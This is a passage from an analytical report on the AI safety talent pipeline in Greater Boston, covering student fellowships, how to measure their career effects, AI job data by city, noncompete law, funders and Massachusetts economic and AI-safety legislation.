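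The same problem applies to people who joined later. Bashkansky did shorter placements in Berkeley and Washington before joining OpenAI, and each may have mattered as much as AISST. At least one of CBAI's first fellows already had a doctorate and a postdoc.

The best evidence of influence is a conversation that Wu described to Harvard Magazine in 2024. He had told Bashkansky that he expected to go into academia instead of working directly on AI safety. She replied that "it's your duty as one of the few people in the world" with the power to change things to use that power. Wu went on to direct AISST and plan a career in AI safety, and he now works in the field at OpenAI. He credits the change to a friend he worked with in the group. But he was already interested enough in AI safety to discuss it with her, and OpenAI might have hired a mathematician of his ability anyway.

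In their *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, organizers also credited visiting professionals at the retreats with having "accelerated several careers," and they introduced their most skilled and engaged students to leading organizations. If a student would have reached the same job two years later without help, the program added two years of work, which matters little over an ordinary career but a great deal if Jurković's forecast is right.

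Other student groups have published larger claims. Khire, yix and colleagues (2026) report in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* that more than 15 members of their group in Atlanta found roles in AI safety during that academic year, which they call an outlier. Such counts help show how many people go from a group to a job, but not how many would have found one without the group.

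To measure the fellowship's effect, an evaluator has to know what happened to similar people who did not take part. In 2022, over 230 people applied for the Boston groups' introductory fellowship and about 130 enrolled. An evaluator could look up what both groups, those who enrolled and those who did not, are doing today. For example, if 13 of the 130 and 6 of the other 100 were now working in AI safety, the rates would be 10% and 6%, and the evaluator would credit the fellowship with about five careers instead of 13. The true effect would probably be smaller still, because the organizers had presumably chosen the more promising applicants.

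AISST could solve that problem by choosing some of its fellows by lot. It accepts about half of its applicants, and it could admit the strongest, turn away the weakest and choose randomly among the rest. But it has too few applicants to get a result quickly. If 5% of those who lost the draw later entered the field and 10% of those who won did, an evaluator would need roughly 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even if AISST chose all of its fellows by lot, with about 50 winners and 50 losers a semester, it would need more than four years of applicants, and would then have to wait to see what they did. Several universities could reach that number sooner by pooling their results.

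Such a trial would also have to account for what the applicants who were turned away did instead. Many would read the same texts online or apply again the next semester, so the comparison would measure only what dinner, discussion and a room in Harvard Square add to freely available material. The trial would also follow only the applicants' careers, not the total amount of safety research. That total would hardly change if a Boston student took a job at OpenAI that an equally good candidate from elsewhere would have filled, even though the job would change the student's life a great deal.

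## Why the jobs are mostly elsewhere

Greater Boston has somewhere between 15 and 40 lasting jobs in AI safety research, and most of the trainees whose careers can be traced went to other places. There are six main explanations:

- Boston lost AI companies in general, so it has few safety jobs because it has few AI jobs.
- Massachusetts long enforced noncompete agreements, and California did not.
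- Safety jobs follow frontier developers, which are mostly in San Francisco and London.
- Early funders and safety organizations gathered in the Bay Area, and later ones joined them.
- Funders paid for training in Boston and for research organizations elsewhere.
- Universities do most of Boston's safety research, and they offer mostly temporary posts.

Several of these explanations could be true at once. The local cases narrow the question to why so few safety employers started or opened offices in Boston, because the city never had a group of them that later left. FLI had no research jobs there to lose, CBAI hires people to support research, and SecureBio is in Cambridge because of biology.

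### AI jobs by city

If safety jobs are just one part of the AI job market, a city should have about the same share of both. Boston's share of AI jobs has long been modest. In an older map by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, San Francisco had 27% of the country's AI workers and Boston had about 5%. San Francisco drew 26% of its AI workers from universities in the eastern United States, while Boston drew only about 5% from the West Coast.

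*2021 Scoring Tech Talent*, a yearly ranking by the real estate firm CBRE, listed Boston among the biggest "brain drain" markets, those that produced more technology graduates than technology jobs. New York was on the same list, so a city can lose many graduates and still have a large AI industry.

In 2023, Boston was one of six metropolitan areas that together had nearly half of the country's generative AI job postings, according to Brookings' *New data shows that without intervention, generative AI jobs will continue to cluster*. But it had fewer new AI postings per resident than Austin, Washington or Raleigh in the first quarter of 2024, according to Axios' *Boston outpaced by other AI hotspots, analysis finds*. Boston had 17.8 per 100,000 residents, compared with 11.7 nationally.

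The newest numbers come from CBRE's *Which markets have the most Tech Talent specializing in Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) and CBRE (2026), a summary of the same report. The 2025 counts come from RENTV's *Seattle-Area Ranks Second Among Top Tech Talent Market Amid Adoption of AI* (2025).

| Measure | Bay Area | New York | Seattle | Boston | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US AI workers, older estimate | 27% | 13% | 9% | about 5% | CSET |
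| New AI postings per 100,000 residents, early 2024 | 49.3 in San Francisco, 142.4 in San Jose | not given | 74.4 | 17.8 | Axios |
| Workers with AI skills, 2025 | 76,079 | 47,245 | 32,965 | not given | RENTV |
| Workers with AI skills, June 2026 | nearly 99,000 | nearly 68,000 | not given | at most about 31,000 | CBRE, except Boston |
| Share of tech workers with AI skills, June 2026 | 26% | 17% | 20% | 17% | CBRE |

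The 31,000 for Boston is an estimate based on Seattle's tech workforce, which was the seventh-largest in 2024, at nearly 185,000. Los Angeles Times' *San Francisco Bay Area dethroned as largest ‘tech talent’ market* (2026) gives or implies larger workforces for six other markets, none of them Boston. Boston's tech workforce was therefore probably smaller than Seattle's, and 17% of 185,000 is about 31,000. The counts rely on LinkedIn profiles, where people list their own skills. The number of AI-skilled workers in the United States and Canada grew by 45% in a year, to 751,000, and some of that growth may come from people updating their profiles.

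On these figures, Boston has at most about 4% of the AI-skilled workers in the two countries. In the 2025 list of safety organizations, it had 5% of the field's technical researchers and 3% of the whole field, although most of those in Boston were trainees. Boston's share of safety researchers is therefore roughly the same as its share of AI-skilled workers.

New York does not fit this pattern. It has more than two thirds as many AI-skilled workers as the Bay Area, so if trainees from Boston had spread out in line with AI jobs, five or six would have gone to New York, compared with the eight who went to the Bay Area. None of the 17 people traced above is known to have gone to New York, though the locations of two are unclear. The sample is small, but it suggests that a large AI workforce does not by itself attract people who want to work on safety.

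Evidence about companies is less favorable to Boston than evidence about workers. Half of the 20 most valuable venture-backed AI companies in the country have a co-founder who attended MIT or Harvard, but none has its headquarters in Massachusetts, according to *Boston seizes on California billionaire tax to lure AI talent*, a Bloomberg article in Accounting Today from the spring of 2026. About 40% of AI-related graduates of Massachusetts universities between 2010 and 2023 stayed in the state, compared with an estimated 80% in California, New York and Texas, according to a local business group's study cited in Miller (2026), *‘I’m Starting to Worry About Massachusetts’*. The comparison may be somewhat unfair, because MIT and Harvard admit many people from other states, and a Californian who studies at MIT and then goes home counts as a loss for Massachusetts.

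It is also unclear whether Boston is still losing ground. AI companies' demand for office space there fell by 48% in the first part of 2026, according to figures from the real estate platform VTS in Banker & Tradesman's *Massachusetts Is Missing Out on Both Parts of the AI Boom*. But CBRE reports that combined tech leasing doubled in five traditional tech markets, including Boston. Both can be right, because the combined total can double even if leasing in one city falls. VTS also measured the space that AI companies were looking for, while CBRE counted leases by all technology companies.

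### What draws AI founders to another city

Founders often blame a shortage of money. They told Bloomberg that a major reason to move to California was its concentration of early-stage investors. The gap between California and Massachusetts in venture capital raised more than quintupled from 2005 to 2025, according to Accounting Today.

Hong, Hsu and Subramanian (2024), in *The Evolution of U.S. Entrepreneurial and Innovation Ecosystems in Artificial Intelligence*, tested this explanation with the careers of 180,138 inventors who had filed at least one AI patent. If an inventor filed two successive patents for different companies in different metropolitan areas, they counted this as a move. They then looked at the inventors who had moved to a startup in one of 26 popular destinations between 2001 and 2018, and compared three possible attractions:

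- Money, measured by the number of new venture capital funds in each city.
- Skilled workers, measured by the number of people in computer science jobs.
- Knowledge, measured by how often the inventor had already cited patents from that city.

Knowledge mattered most. The paper reports that each doubling of citations raised the likelihood of moving by 23%, but its calculations seem to use natural logarithms. If so, the 23% applies to about 2.7 times as many citations, and a doubling raises the likelihood by about 16%. An extra 100,000 computer science workers raised it by 7.6%, but only after a breakthrough in image recognition in 2012. The supply of venture capital made almost no difference. The results were similar without Silicon Valley, so they don't depend on that one unusual region.

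The study found associations, which don't prove causation, and it counted funds instead of dollars. Safety researchers rarely patent anything, but they probably care at least as much as inventors do about being near the people whose work they build on. Much of what students in Boston read about alignment came from people in Berkeley, San Francisco, London and Oxford. If the same pattern holds for safety researchers, a new fund for safety startups in Boston would attract fewer people than a few respected senior researchers would.

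### Noncompete agreements

A noncompete agreement temporarily bars a company's former employees from working for a competitor. California has refused to enforce nearly all of them since 1872, but Massachusetts courts enforced them if the terms seemed reasonable.

AnnaLee Saxenian's book *Regional Advantage* (1994) compares Silicon Valley with Route 128, the highway around Boston where many computer companies had their offices. The two regions were rivals in the 1970s, but Silicon Valley later pulled far ahead. Saxenian thought the main reason was culture. Engineers in California changed jobs often and discussed technical problems with friends at other companies, so good ideas spread. The big companies on Route 128 did more of their work in-house, kept it secret and expected loyalty.

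In 1999 the legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued that this culture had a legal cause. Engineers in Massachusetts who joined a rival could be sued for breaking a noncompete agreement, but California didn't enforce these agreements, so engineers there could change jobs immediately. Each company would rather keep its own staff, but all of them may gain when employees are free to move, because new employees bring knowledge with them. No company has a reason to give up its noncompetes alone, so the law has to void them for everyone.

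Massachusetts reformed its law in 2018. For agreements signed since that October:

- The restriction can usually last no more than 12 months.
- The employer has to pay at least half of the person's salary during that time or offer something else that both sides agree on.
- Employers cannot enforce a noncompete against people they lay off, hourly workers entitled to overtime, or students in internships and other short-term jobs.

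Some founders still blame noncompetes. Will Manidis, who started a software company in Boston, told Miller that the state's rules had made it hard to recruit engineers. He eventually left for New York, where courts also enforce reasonable noncompetes. English courts do too, yet London has a leading AI developer. So noncompetes may slow the growth of a city's AI industry, but they do not prevent a city from having one.

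Hong and colleagues used changes in noncompete laws as part of a check on their main results. If a positive change in their data means stricter enforcement, inventors were more likely to leave a place that became stricter and less likely to move to one, but only by 0.006 and 0.008 percentage points. About 6% of inventors moved to one of the 26 destinations between two patents, or an average of 0.23% per destination, so the laws changed the chance of a particular move by roughly 3%.

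Noncompetes must have even less direct effect on most safety organizations in Boston. A nonprofit that wants others to adopt its methods has little reason to stop a former employee from using them, and professors and students are free to change universities. HAIST, MAIA and CBAI all started four years after the noncompete reform, so noncompetes cannot explain why their members left.

Noncompete law may also have had a more indirect effect. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which is now one of the largest employers of safety researchers. They could start a competing company at once in California, but in Massachusetts an employer with enforceable noncompete agreements might have delayed them by a year, which is a long time in AI. The law may therefore be part of the reason frontier developers are in San Francisco, though no study has tested this.

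### Frontier developers and London

Developers employ fewer safety researchers than their prominence suggests. On the 2025 list, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had 90 of about 600 technical researchers, or 15%. If they actually had 300, as the rough count of safety staff at AI companies suggests, their share would have been 37%. Even then, most of the jobs would have been at nonprofits, universities and government institutes. The developers' locations can therefore explain where most safety jobs are only if other organizations want to be near them.

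Being near AI companies is plausibly an advantage. METR tests companies' models, and its staff can learn a lot by talking to the people who built them. Many researchers move between companies and nonprofits, which they can do without moving house if both are in the same city. But these arguments rest mostly on what people in the field say. NDIF has shown that researchers can experiment on a model hundreds of miles away, so at least some of the advantage could disappear if companies gave outsiders remote access.

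The timing also counts against this explanation, because the Bay Area was ahead of Boston before OpenAI and Anthropic existed. In July 2015, five months before OpenAI started, Bay Area researchers won far more of FLI's first grant money than Boston researchers did. MIRI had already been in the Bay Area for years. OpenAI and Anthropic later widened the lead.

London is the best example of a city where an unhappy safety researcher can change employers without moving. DeepMind has been there since 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In 2023 the British government set up what is now the AI Security Institute, which gave the city a second large employer. Anthropic was also advertising alignment research posts in London in April 2026. In Boston, someone who leaves a university group may find that SecureBio is the only other employer with several safety posts, and its work requires an interest in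 biology.

The two London employers also have different funders, Google for DeepMind and the Treasury for the institute, whereas Boston's student groups and CBAI depend largely on a single foundation. A new minister could close a government institute, but it can offer careers on a scale that few charities can match.

Boston could not easily have copied London. Governments tend to put institutes near their ministries, and the American counterpart to Britain's institute is in the Washington area. London is also a much larger city. The Future of Humanity Institute was working on AI safety in Oxford, about an hour away by train, before DeepMind existed. London's success fits the idea that jobs follow developers, but early safety organizations nearby probably helped too.

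### New York and the East Coast office

AI companies that want an office on the East Coast have tended to choose New York. In 2026 Anthropic leased a 16-story building there with room for more than 1,700 desks, according to Diario Libre's *Anthropic alquila un edificio de 16 plantas en Nueva York* (2026). The company began the year with fewer than 500 employees in the city and expected to finish it with more than 1,000. In 2024 OpenAI chose a building less than a mile away, and Google has a large office in the same neighborhood.

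The New York building is almost 19 times the size of Anthropic's new office in Cambridge. Anthropic leased 113,000 square feet in Seattle, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Anthropic expands in Seattle, signs South Lake Union lease*. That is nearly five times the size of the Cambridge office, even though Seattle is a short flight from the company's headquarters.

New York's main advantage seems to be customers. Anthropic named the investment bank Goldman Sachs among its local clients, and a CBRE executive told the Los Angeles Times that financial companies had adopted AI early. She also mentioned public transport and the size of the city, which lets a company grow quickly without running out of people to hire. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its Cambridge lease, but its customers there are life scientists.

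An office that opens to serve customers does not necessarily bring safety research. In April 2026, Anthropic already had hundreds of employees in New York but advertised no alignment jobs there, although a biological safety researcher could work from that office. One month of vacancies is limited evidence, but it suggests that developers put safety jobs where their main research teams are, not in every office they open.

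According to Stirm Group, Roy Hirshland, North America chairman of the real estate brokerage Savills, wondered whether small offices like Anthropic's in Boston were footholds for recruiting local graduates or would grow as large as Google's and Amazon's. If Anthropic's office grows to 120 people who work on products or with biotech companies, Boston will have more AI jobs but perhaps no more safety jobs.

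### The organizations that were there first

The Bay Area's head start could have kept growing by itself. Suppose that in any three months, each safety employer has a one-in-five chance of having an opening that suits a particular researcher. The researcher's chance of finding at least one opening is 89% in a city with ten employers and 36% in a city with two. People whose grants may run out next year therefore have a good reason to prefer the city with more employers. Employers then follow them there, which widens the gap.

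Economists have described this process since Alfred Marshall in the 19th century. Jesse Zhang, a Harvard graduate, told Bloomberg that he put his AI company in San Francisco to be in a more established ecosystem. CBAI held one of its earliest bootcamps in Berkeley, which also fits this pattern.

Some of the organizations credited with starting the Bay Area's AI safety community began elsewhere. MIRI started in Atlanta and GiveWell in New York, and both later moved west. FLI moved from Boston to California. If the founders had stayed where they started, the field would have had centers in Atlanta, New York and Boston.

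People in the effective altruism movement have suggested that MIRI and GiveWell moved to the Bay Area to be near their funders. Others think the Bay Area would have become the center of AI safety anyway, because Google, Stanford and Berkeley had already made it the center of AI. Both explanations are opinions from people who know the history, and nobody seems to have checked them against the organizations' records. FLI's move probably had more to do with where its executive director lived.

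### Training grants in Boston

The grant records partly support the idea that funders treated Boston as a place for training. Most of the $3.87 million that Open Philanthropy recommended to CBAI was for the student groups or Harvard students, and no announced grant was for hiring permanent researchers.

However, the funder also paid for research in David Bau's group at Northeastern, and FLI supported Stephen Casper's doctoral research at MIT. The papers and profiles that mention this support do not give the amounts, so the totals for training and research in Boston cannot be compared. FLI's first round is better evidence of how one funder divided research money between cities, and Boston got very little. But FLI awarded that money to proposals that reviewers had judged, so Boston's share may have been low because few people there applied.

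Funders also cannot support an organization that no one has proposed. CBAI's founders wanted to train students and got money to do so. There is no public record of a group being refused money to start a safety research institute in Boston, though there may have been some, since such refusals rarely become public.

If Open Philanthropy had spent the whole $3.87 million on researchers instead, it could have paid for about six people for three years, at $200,000 a year each including benefits and other costs. That would have been a noticeable addition to the city's 15 to 40 such jobs, but Boston would still have had few. The city would also have lost the programs that introduced many of its students to the field. The choice of grants can therefore explain at most a small part of the shortage, unless those six people had gone on to attract other money and staff.

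### Temporary university posts

The evidence is clearest for universities. Groups like Bau's train far more people than they can keep, so most trainees have to find other employers.

This does not explain why those employers are in other cities, since Berkeley, Stanford and Oxford also train many people for each professorship. Boston's biologists have much the same kinds of university posts, but they can also apply to scores of local biotechnology companies. That industry has been in a slump, and venture funding for local biotech companies fell 17% in the first half of 2025, according to Miller. Even so, a biologist who finishes a postdoc at Harvard has far more places to apply nearby than an alignment researcher does.

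### What Massachusetts is doing about it

State and business leaders spent much of 2026 trying to attract AI companies. Governor Maura Healey met with Anthropic and the startup accelerator Y Combinator in San Francisco. Y Combinator told Bloomberg it was looking into an office in Cambridge. At the time of Healey's trip, Californians were debating a one-time 5% tax on fortunes above $1 billion, which is headed for the November ballot. The tax could apply to founders whose wealth is all in shares they cannot yet sell, and Healey's economic development secretary said Massachusetts could gain if it passed.

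A group of local companies, including the fitness business Whoop and the AI music company Suno, launched the Massachusetts AI Coalition in January. They want to double the number of Massachusetts technology and biotech companies worth at least $1 billion, now about 120, within five years. They are offering free computing, office space and introductions to founders who commit to staying for six months. Ryan Durkin of Whoop, who leads the coalition, told Bloomberg that moving is very hard for a startup with ten employees. Boston's mayor, Michelle Wu, suggested turning Harvard's land in the Allston neighborhood into a campus for "applied AI," which means using AI in fields such as medicine instead of building the most powerful models.

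In April 2026, Governor Maura Healey sent the legislature an economic development bill (Healey, 2026). It would let utilities offer cheaper electricity to large companies that move to the state, as long as other customers do not pay more (Massachusetts Executive Office of Economic Development, *MASS WINS*, 2026). The Senate's version authorized $325.1 million in borrowing and $100 million in direct spending (Massachusetts Senate, *Senate No. 3178*, 2026). It included $25 million for robotics, according to a summary on a state senator's website (*Economic Development Bill*).

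None of these incentives is specifically for safety research. A for-profit safety company such as Goodfire, which works on interpretability, could probably use some of them, since it needs computing and office space like any other startup. A nonprofit or university group would get little from a program that aims to produce billion-dollar companies. A focus on applied AI might help organizations like SecureBio, whose work depends on local biologists, but it leaves frontier model development to California, along with the safety teams that work beside the developers.

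Cambridge officials also talked about Anthropic's lease mostly in terms of the local economy. A city spokesman said it would strengthen Cambridge as a center for AI and quantum technology, and a councillor said it showed why the city needed a fund for job training, according to Cambridge Day.

The same Senate bill does contain safety rules. Developers of the largest models would have to publish plans for avoiding catastrophes, and the attorney general could sue them for violations. State senator Barry Finegold had already combined the two aims in an earlier bill. It would have created a fund for AI startups and required the riskiest models to have a full shutdown switch, according to the Massachusetts Legislature. OpenAI objected to the new rules in August, Ryan (2026) reported in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*.

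One proposal could create safety jobs. It would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess whether their models could cause a catastrophe, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. If it applied to five companies, they would need 15 evaluations a year. SecureBio might do some of the biological testing. But a company in San Francisco could hire METR, in Berkeley, instead, so a Massachusetts law could create jobs in California. It is unclear whether the proposal has become law.

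Some business commentators fear that the state is driving companies away. Scott Van Voorhis, a columnist for Banker & Tradesman, blamed mixed signals from politicians, including a pause in plans for a tax credit for a large data center. State politics seem to have had little effect on Anthropic, which signed its Cambridge lease in September while the safety rules were under debate.

### Explanations that are hard to separate

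There are useful data on AI jobs, moves by inventors, training grants and university posts. But the claims that safety organizations need to be near developers, and that MIRI and GiveWell moved because of funders, rest mainly on the opinions of people in the field. Data on technology companies support the argument about noncompetes, but there are almost no such data on safety research.

The effects of frontier developers and early safety organizations are the hardest to separate, because both have been growing in the Bay Area since 2015. They have also helped each other, since Anthropic hires people from nonprofits and new nonprofits open near Anthropic. A researcher who moves from Boston to Berkeley gets closer to both, and probably could not say how much each one mattered. Comparing Boston with London does not separate the two effects either, because London had DeepMind and was close to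 the institute in Oxford.

The effects of early organizations are just as hard to separate from those of funders' choices. A foundation that wants to support good research will give money to places that already have experienced researchers, who can then hire more. The grants would look the same whether the funder preferred the Bay Area or chose the best proposals. Rejected applications would help distinguish the two, but funders seldom publish them.

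Future hiring could better test whether developers determine where the jobs are. If Anthropic moved a safety team to Cambridge and new nonprofits followed within a few years, that would be strong evidence that they do, because Boston lacks the Bay Area's older organizations. If a well-funded safety institute opened in Boston without a developer's research team nearby and kept its senior staff, that would suggest developers matter less.
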